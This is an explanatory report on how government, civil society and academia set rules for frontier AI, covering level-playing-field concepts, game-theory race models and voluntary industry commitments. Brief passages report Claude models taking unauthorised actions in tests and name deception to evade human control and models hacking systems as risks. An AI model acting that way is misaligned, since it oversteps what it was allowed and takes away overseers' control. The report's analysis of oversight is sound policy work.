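# Government, Civil Society and Academia in Setting Rules for Frontier AI: The Role of a Level Playing Field

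## What is a level playing field in frontier AI, and who writes the rules?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies, most of them American, train these models and compete for the same customers, engineers and investors. Several of them now say that this competition is itself a hazard. Careful testing and slower releases take time and money, and a company that adopts them alone loses ground to rivals that do not. These companies are asking for a level playing field, in which competitors face the same rules so that none gains by skipping a precaution the others must take. The term has at least two meanings, which differ in practice as soon as a rule costs money to obey, and it leaves open who should write the rules.

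### Frontier AI and its developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offered an early definition of "frontier AI" for policy. It applied the term to highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions the paper discusses apply before anyone knows whether a given model has a dangerous ability.

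They conceded that this was too imprecise for a regulator and suggested first filtering for models trained with more than some very large amount of computation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses a similar threshold. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

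*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier systems only by comparison, as those with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". Under that definition, a model leaves the frontier when better ones arrive, even if it is no safer than before. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, would miss models that reach the same ability with less computation, which Anderljung and colleagues expected better data and algorithms to make possible.

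*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the five major developers most vocal about regulation. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google does its frontier work through its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI is also a leading developer but is not on that list.

### Equal rules or equal chances

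Economists found the phrase "level playing field" ambiguous long before AI companies began using it. In *Equal rules or equal opportunities?*, Appelman, Onderstal and colleagues (2003) at CPB, the Dutch bureau for economic policy analysis, distinguished two meanings. On a rules-based field, the state's laws, taxes and subsidies treat all firms in equal circumstances alike. On an outcome-based field, all firms have the same expected profit, which is a strict definition of equal chances. Where firms differ, the state can equalize their chances only by compensating the weaker ones.

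The two meanings can support opposite policies. CPB cites an economist who wanted to level auctions by giving disadvantaged bidders a proportional advantage, and the British politician Robin Cook, who wanted to level European markets by cutting state aid.

Suppose a law makes every developer pay for the same independent safety test before it releases a model, and the test costs $5 million (the figures here are invented). A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion spends 0.025% of it on the test, while a start-up with yearly revenue of $20 million spends 25%. The playing field is level in the equal-rules sense, because both developers have the same duty, but it is far from level in the equal-chances sense, because the test takes a much larger share of the start-up's revenue.

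Appelman and colleagues take equal rules as the default. The state sets the same conditions for everyone and lets firms compete, because helping a weaker firm may only let an inefficient producer take customers from an efficient one. They allow exceptions, such as where unequal rules in public procurement would encourage new products, or where countries want different things. They reject fully equal chances outright, since differences between firms are mostly useful. If a market fails, some levelling of chances may be worthwhile, preferably through rules that are the same for all, because officials find it hard to design the right help for particular firms. In one of their cases, Dutch motorway petrol stations, four companies held most of the sites, and newcomers would have entered an auction knowing less than the owners did. The government relied mainly on rules common to all bidders to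 make entry easier.

Applied to AI, this would favour a public testing service open to every developer over a cash subsidy for start-ups. It gives less guidance on exemptions, the usual way of sparing small companies, because their fit with equal rules depends on what counts as "equal circumstances". If a threshold tracks danger, a developer below it is in a different position, so exempting it is consistent with equal rules. A revenue threshold is harder to defend on those grounds, because a company with little revenue may still train a dangerous model.

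Neither sense determines how strict the rules should be. If no law requires any testing, the field is still level in the equal-rules sense. The case for a particular precaution must rest on something else, usually the harm that a careless developer does to people who are neither its customers nor its rivals. Once that case is made, the level playing field is a reason to apply the precaution to every developer.

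### Three fields, not one

Public argument tends to run together three separate contests.

One level playing field is among the leading developers. They are close in ability and all have money, so equal rules give them nearly equal chances. They worry about losing time. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reported in December 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's six-week delay of a new model "very substantial" because American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. OpenAI's position is similar. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* also quotes their claim that without shared safety standards, more cautious developers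 would be at a competitive disadvantage.

Another contest is between those companies and smaller entrants, including developers who release their models for anyone to download. The invented $5 million test would be hard on these entrants. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while start-ups would find it much harder. Critics therefore suspect regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the interests of the industry they govern.

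The last is between countries, where the idea of fairness has shifted. *The concept of the level playing field in International Economic Law* (Tokas, 2024) finds no agreed definition in trade law either. The traditional view was that each country set its own labour and environmental rules, and competition was fair if all traders had the same opportunity to exploit the differences. In 1952 a panel under the GATT, the post-war trade treaty, ruled that a country could not make favourable treatment of a trading partner depend on that partner's regulatory standards. Rich countries have since moved towards the opposite idea, that producers everywhere should carry similar regulatory burdens. Tokas thinks that these burdens need not be fully equal and that each case should be judged separately.

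CPB similarly argues that if foreign governments subsidise their shipyards, the Netherlands may do best to leave the playing field uneven and let its consumers benefit from cheap ships. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because a badly tested foreign model could do harm at home.

A rule that levels one of the three fields can tilt another. An American law requiring testing would hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the same standard, but it could also burden American start-ups, and it would not apply to Chinese developers unless they sold their models in the United States. President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei also cites the rivalry with China, but he calls for tighter export controls on chips, which he thinks would give American companies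 room to be more careful.

### From company policy to licence

Rules for frontier AI differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that breaks them. A proposal from late 2026 can illustrate the whole range. It calls for a waiting period between the end of a model's training and its use in building better models.

The weakest form of waiting period is a company policy. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Anthropic wrote this rule and can drop it, and if it does, it will answer mainly to its own board, staff and customers. The most developed company policies are safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a developer sets out how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at given levels of danger.

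A voluntary commitment adds a public promise, often one that several companies make together at a government's request. The British government proposed five principles around the time of its 2023 AI Safety Summit, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic endorsed them. In September 2026, leading American companies signed a White House accord on policing themselves. If several companies promised the same 14 days, one that broke the promise would damage its reputation but would not be fined. Amodei welcomed the White House accord, but he holds that one company breaking its promises is enough to endanger the public.

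Technical standards are detailed methods, usually written by expert committees. For the waiting period, a standard would have to define when training ends and what counts as using a model to improve its successor. Without these definitions, a company could obey the rule while evading its purpose. A standard has no binding force unless a contract or law refers to it.

A statute is binding from the start, and an agency or a court can punish a breach. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one his company plans to test. A licence requirement goes further, because the developer must show that the model is safe enough and get an authority's permission before proceeding. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them.

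This order ranks rules by legal force, which may not match their effect. A strict company policy that people follow may prevent more harm than a vague statute. A rule can also gain legal force over time. For example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body whose reviews would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of market access.

### Government, civil society and academia

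In the weaker forms, the companies largely write their own rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts precautions because its rivals do or might. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The obvious alternatives are government, civil society and academia, which have very unequal powers.

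Only government can compel compliance, by passing laws, inspecting, fining and refusing permission. But government consists of several bodies that often disagree. In the United States, states have passed their own AI laws, while the federal executive has tried to displace them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement among those attempts, none of which is a statute. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

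EPIC belongs to civil society, which Narayanan and colleagues describe as a broad category outside government and the private sector whose members often hold opposing views. These groups can sue, publish, campaign and answer official consultations, but they cannot order a company to do anything. This report counts trade associations such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association as industry because they speak for their member companies.

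Academia means universities and research institutes. Its power lies in knowledge: it can devise tests, check the companies' claims and train the people whom regulators hire. The line between it and industry is blurry. Narayanan and colleagues chose *Frontier AI Regulation* as their example of an academic proposal, yet seven of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. (The authors noted that nobody's employer had thereby endorsed it.)

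That mixed parentage makes the paper's conclusion more interesting. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step and judged it unlikely to be enough. They gave three reasons for targeted regulation: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and models can spread quickly to people who remove the safeguards. Their answer had three building blocks:

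- processes for setting and updating safety standards, with participants from outside the industry as well as inside it;
- registration and reporting duties, so that regulators can see what developers are doing;
- mechanisms to secure compliance, from voluntary certification up to penalties and licences.

They also outlined some initial standards, including risk assessment before release and scrutiny by outside experts. Much of this reappears three years later in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), whose five principles for legislation begin with risk assessment, testing and auditing. He goes further by calling for legal limits on the pace of development and for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's work.

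### Fair competition and prohibited practices

Rules of fair competition govern how companies win business from each other. Competition law, for example, stops rivals from fixing prices and dominant firms from shutting others out. A prohibited practice, by contrast, is conduct that a rule forbids to every competitor, either outright or until a stated condition is met, because of the harm it may do to anyone. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a civil society proposal published in August 2023 by the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and EPIC, proposes both kinds of rule. As Narayanan and colleagues summarise it, the Federal Trade Commission would intervene in the structure of the industry to prevent "toxic competition", and Congress would ban certain unacceptable uses of AI.

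The waiting period is a conditional prohibition because it forbids one use of a new model until the period ends. OpenAI's essay proposes another, under which developers could not pass each successive capability threshold until they had shown that their safeguards were sufficient. A prohibition that binds everyone also levels the field in the equal-rules sense, so the two kinds of rule are easy to confuse. They can also conflict. If rival companies agree to hold back a product, their motive may be public safety, but competition law exists to prevent such agreements.

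### The position in December 2026

Binding laws include California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act, but the United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slower pace. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, is being rewritten in a way that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic co-author may go ahead without her Republican partner. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January while Donald Trump remains president, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) sees openings for legislation in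 both parties but calls its scope and timing uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for shared limits, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says there is no way forward without regulation. Amodei wants the limits in federal law, as a minimum that states could exceed.

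## Why would a careful company want its rivals bound by the same rules?

When a rule also binds its rivals, a careful company keeps customers it would otherwise lose to them. A small game with invented numbers shows how far this argument holds.

### A game with two companies

Two developers, A and B, each choose between developing carefully and developing fast. The payoffs represent what the companies value, which is mostly profit, and leave out harm to the public.

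| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| **A is fast** | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to be careful or fast. If B is careful, A earns 50 by being careful and 70 by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 20 by being careful and 40 by being fast. A earns 20 more by being fast whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore go fast and earn 40 each, when they would have earned 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both companies sincerely prefer the careful outcome.

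Suppose an inspector catches a fast developer with probability p and fines it F. Going fast costs pF on average, so being careful is more profitable once pF exceeds 20. If the inspector catches half the offenders, the fine must exceed 40. If she catches one in ten, it must exceed 200, and the company must be able to pay it. With a large enough fine, both companies are careful, neither is fined, and each earns 50 instead of 40. A purely selfish company could therefore ask for regulation, as long as it also binds its rival.

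The same company could earn even more, 70, under a rule that bound only its rival. This is a good reason to read the details of any rule a company proposes. The game also doesn't show whether the public needs a rule. If both companies earned 60 when both were fast, neither would ask for a rule, no matter how many outsiders got hurt.

The remedy changes if joint care is worth 80 to each company, perhaps because customers buy more from an industry they trust, or because both companies fear a disaster that would ruin them. If B is careful, A now gets 80 from care and 70 from speed, so it will stay careful without the threat of a fine. If B is fast, A still does better by going fast, getting 40 instead of 20. This is called a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

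In a stag hunt, company A does better by being careful only if company B is careful too, so A needs assurance that B will be. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, A's expected payoff is 80q + 20(1 − q) from care and 70q + 40(1 − q) from speed. Care is the better choice once q exceeds two-thirds. An outside inspector whose reports both companies believe might provide enough assurance, even without any power to punish.

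Both results fail if one competitor isn't bound by the rule. Suppose the expected fine of 25 in the prisoner's dilemma applies only to A. B goes fast. A would earn 20 by being careful or 15 by going fast (40 minus 25), so it obeys the rule and earns 20 while B earns 70. B is still cutting corners, and A has a strong reason to lobby for repeal because it earns half of what it would have earned with no rule.

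In the stag hunt, suppose B still values joint care at only 50 and no rule covers B. B goes fast whatever A does, and A's best reply is to go fast too. Assurance fails because B really will go fast. In a larger industry, the damage depends on how much one fast company can take from the others. The obvious example of such a company is a developer under a foreign government, but a domestic start-up below a legal threshold could have the same effect.

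### Does it help to know how strong your rivals are?

The game takes its payoffs as given, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives them from a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams and e = 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

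They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
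| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor anyone else's. A team that knows it is weak gambles by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. When all teams know each other's strength, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. The level of enmity also determines whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's strength or only their own. In the two rows where e = 0.5, knowing everyone's is safer.

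More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak team that takes risks is then unlikely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

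The percentages come from a simplified model, so they are not forecasts. In the model, the race happens once and has a single finish line, there are no customers or regulators, and every team dislikes every other team equally. The dangerous information in the paper is about capability rather than a rival's safety record, which A needed in the stag hunt, so the paper is not a case against disclosure rules in general.

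Even on capability, a newer model gives the opposite result. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the leader's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

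The two results conflict less than they seem to. In a one-time race, a team can use information only to decide how much risk to take, but in a race that continues over time, it can also use information to respond to a rival that stops cooperating. AI companies release systems repeatedly, so the later model looks closer to their situation, though it includes only two firms and treats a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the losses to society would find pacing easier.

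### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked with a general version of the two-company table. All three were then at OpenAI. A company cooperates, in their account, if its expected payoff from care exceeds its expected payoff from speed, given how likely it thinks the rival is to be careful. The two-thirds threshold above is one case of this condition. They list five things that make cooperation more likely:

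- more confidence that the others will cooperate;
- a larger gain when everyone is careful;
- a smaller loss from being careful alone;
- a smaller gain from being fast alone;
- a larger loss when everyone is fast.

Fines and liability affect the last two. Customers who pay more for safe products increase what companies gain when all of them are careful, and reduce what a company loses by being careful alone. Askell and colleagues think this is why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom: regulation, lawsuits and customers have made safety failures expensive for them. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers can't judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. They explain Microsoft's 2018 request for regulation of facial recognition in the same terms, since a company that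 bears none of the cost of misuse may find safeguards unprofitable.

A price war has the same structure as a race to the bottom, but it benefits customers. So an agreement between companies is not justified just because they would all gain from it. Companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research.

The paper acknowledges its simplifications. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, which may not exist if latecomers can copy the leader cheaply. It treats care as all or nothing. It also assumes that each company correctly understands what the other is doing, though in practice a company may misjudge this and cut safety without meaning to defect.

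A little experimental evidence suggests that people in a race watch each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between a safe step and an unsafe one. The unsafe step moved a player 1.5 times as far and earned more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

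The two researchers had predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely, and that personal attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). These findings were exploratory and came from 338 individuals, so they are weak evidence about companies, but they fit the idea that restraint depends on seeing restraint in others.

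### When a rule makes things worse

Every rule discussed so far has helped, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a rule would not. In its model, companies copy whichever company is doing best instead of calculating an equilibrium. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability r. Suppose the prize for finishing first is much larger than anything earned along the way.

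If both companies in a pair are unsafe, they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − r. Both would do better being safe when s(1 − r) is less than 1, which means r > 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads by imitation only if it also does well against a mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe company gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Before allowing for speed and setbacks, an unsafe company gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total. Safety therefore spreads only if r > 1 − 1/(3s).

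If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The range between them is a dilemma zone, where companies would be better off acting safely but end up acting unsafely, so a rule helps. Above 0.78 they act safely anyway. Below 0.33 a ban on risky development makes them worse off, because the gain in speed outweighs the occasional setback. The dilemma zone grows with more than two racers, because a single reckless team is enough to win. When the prize is far away, companies may instead be too cautious, and a regulator would do better to encourage risk.

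The warning against needless rules deserves some weight, but it comes from a model that measures welfare as the average payoff of the racers. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the setback across all the racers, and in the short race the boundaries did not move. Neither version counts people outside the race, such as someone whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack. Counting them would lower the level of risk at which safety becomes the better outcome, so the warning applies better to ordinary product failures than to the severe risks that frontier AI laws address.

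A regulator would also have to know which zone the industry was in, which is hard to tell early on. To address this, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed a voluntary pledge in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Companies may sign a mutual pledge to be safe, and only those that sign and then cheat face a penalty, which slows them down. Companies that refuse to sign may take risks freely, but signatories do not restrain themselves when competing with them. In their simulations, this made the dilemma zone safer than punishment alone did, without restricting risk-takers where risk was low. The result depends on someone detecting and punishing the cheating. Most AI pledges so far have carried no penalty, so the result does not cover them.

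### The race to the top

Amodei argues that commercial pressure can raise standards as well as lower them. In what he calls a race to the top, a company publishes its safety techniques and shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and rivals copy those practices to keep up.

Amodei's best example is recruitment. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

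Suppose that in the two-company game, when only one company is careful, engineers and customers worth t move to it from the fast one. The careful company then earns 20 + t, and the fast one earns 70 − t. If t exceeds 20, the same threshold as for the expected fine, a company earns more by being careful whatever its rival does. A strong enough reputation could therefore have the same effect as a regulator's fine, provided that engineers and customers can tell which company is careful.

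*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the idea that customers reward safety. It models a provider selling AI access to businesses that bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so the provider can charge more for safer AI. In the model, competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's spending on safety. The model does not cover developers racing each other, and harm to third parties would still need separate treatment.

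The recruiting story rests on Amodei's word, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. He also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, because it has more influence over the others, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes up that concession on his Substack, thezvi. He argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards good practice, and draws its rivals into both. That could still be worthwhile if the best of these practices were good enough, but he considers them woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees to some extent but thinks the example would be less powerful, so they disagree partly about how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back. Mowshowitz also has a smaller worry about the recruits. A candidate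 may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and a rival may then overestimate how much engineers care about it.

### Anthropic's choices in 2026

Anthropic is the natural test case because it has the strongest stated commitment to the race to the top. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, a change Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

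In the terms of the game, the old pledge committed Anthropic to be careful whatever its rivals did, and the new one commits it only when it can be careful without falling behind. This resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' full-information race, whose safety level rises and falls with its lead. A more charitable reading is that a pause by a company without a lead would hardly slow the frontier, so the old pledge added little safety. On either reading, Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals. The company itself said in June that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that if one company stopped alone, the others would race ahead, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*.

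Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down on its own, at least in part. After its models took unauthorised actions during tests, it paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI were taking such measures, but neither was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

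The largest step was the six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. It moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model, the initial stage of its training, from November to January at the earliest. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay would continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. No law required Anthropic's rivals to wait too, and the simple prisoner's dilemma predicts that no company would delay under those conditions.

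There are reasons to discount it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The prospectus for the company's stock market listing, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The company also kept selling, and released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Tech Trenches still believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

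Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, and weak evidence against the claim that being careful costs a company money.

A race to the top also requires rivals to follow. The clearest case so far is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to admit in September. OpenAI then made the same promise, although Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised. A developer that admits evaluators gives up some privacy and accepts some inconvenience, but it loses much less time than it would by holding back a training run, and outsiders can see whether it has let them in. Reputation may be enough to spread practices of that kind but too weak to spread long delays, though there have been too few cases to be sure. Amodei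 made a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did but leaving limits on the pace of development to coordination among companies. He said some of that coordination would need government support to be legal.

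## How well have voluntary commitments worked?

Embedded evaluators are a recent addition to a series of promises that began in July 2023, when seven AI companies made safety commitments to the White House. Developers have made several more since, usually at a government's request. The main ones compare as follows.

| | Who joined | What they promised | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
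| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Eight things, including outside testing, security and public reporting | Nobody | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | A published safety framework, and no model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | Mainly the company | None |
| Framework under the US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Early government access to frontier models | The federal government | Terms unpublished in early September |
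| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Four layers of controls and audits | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

### What the companies promised

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) list the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies agreed to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, and to have outsiders do the same. They also agreed to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model), and reward people who reported vulnerabilities. Finally, they promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change.

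The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company behind the frontier could read it as not applying to its products. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model. Apple joined the following July. All of the companies intended to keep these promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

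Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports, partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments, but it doesn't inspect its members on the public's behalf.

The Seoul commitments went further in one respect. The signatories, including Chinese, South Korean and Emirati companies, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. But each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite its framework later. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026 looks hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether it was a breach.

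The June 2026 framework is difficult to assess because its text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what it does after a bad result. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, describes a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access, and urges President Trump to publish the terms. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the signatories came from both left and right.

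The accord of 29 September is public and fits on one page. Its title refers to "super intelligence", but this is mostly a matter of vocabulary, since Trump has told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack into systems "in unintended ways";
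- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed commitments in 2023, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

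A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each signatory's business and publicly verifiable. The accord does poorly on all three. It leaves "robust" controls undefined, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as Anthropic. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the main instruction to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord does improve on 2023 by having an outsider examine a company's controls as well as its models, and by making part of the board responsible for the result.

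### Did the companies keep the 2023 promises?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on each. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described; leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

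The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed a year after the first group. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The forum may have helped its members score higher, but the gap is weak evidence of this because they are also the companies with the most frontier models to document.

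Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated content, but many earned those points automatically because they make no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, although a stolen frontier model could do a great deal of harm. The paper gives their average score as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Only the 17 percent figure fits its other numbers. Eleven companies scored zero and the three best scored two-thirds, which leaves two with one-third each and an average of just under 17 percent.

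Companies also did poorly at sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. But all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to advertise.

### What the public can and cannot see

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish proof. Some secrecy is also sensible, because a full account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them.

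The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when other conduct undercut it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company may also have planned a measure before signing, so a point does not show that the promise made any difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report within six months on what they did for each commitment, which would help to distinguish new measures from those already planned.

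They also describe an earlier check by Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review, who asked the first seven signatories what they had done and received six replies. She found progress on red-teaming (attacking one's own models) and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. The two studies largely agree, but both depend on what companies chose to disclose, so their agreement is only modest corroboration. Both are also old by the standards of this industry, and neither covers the Seoul commitments or the accord.

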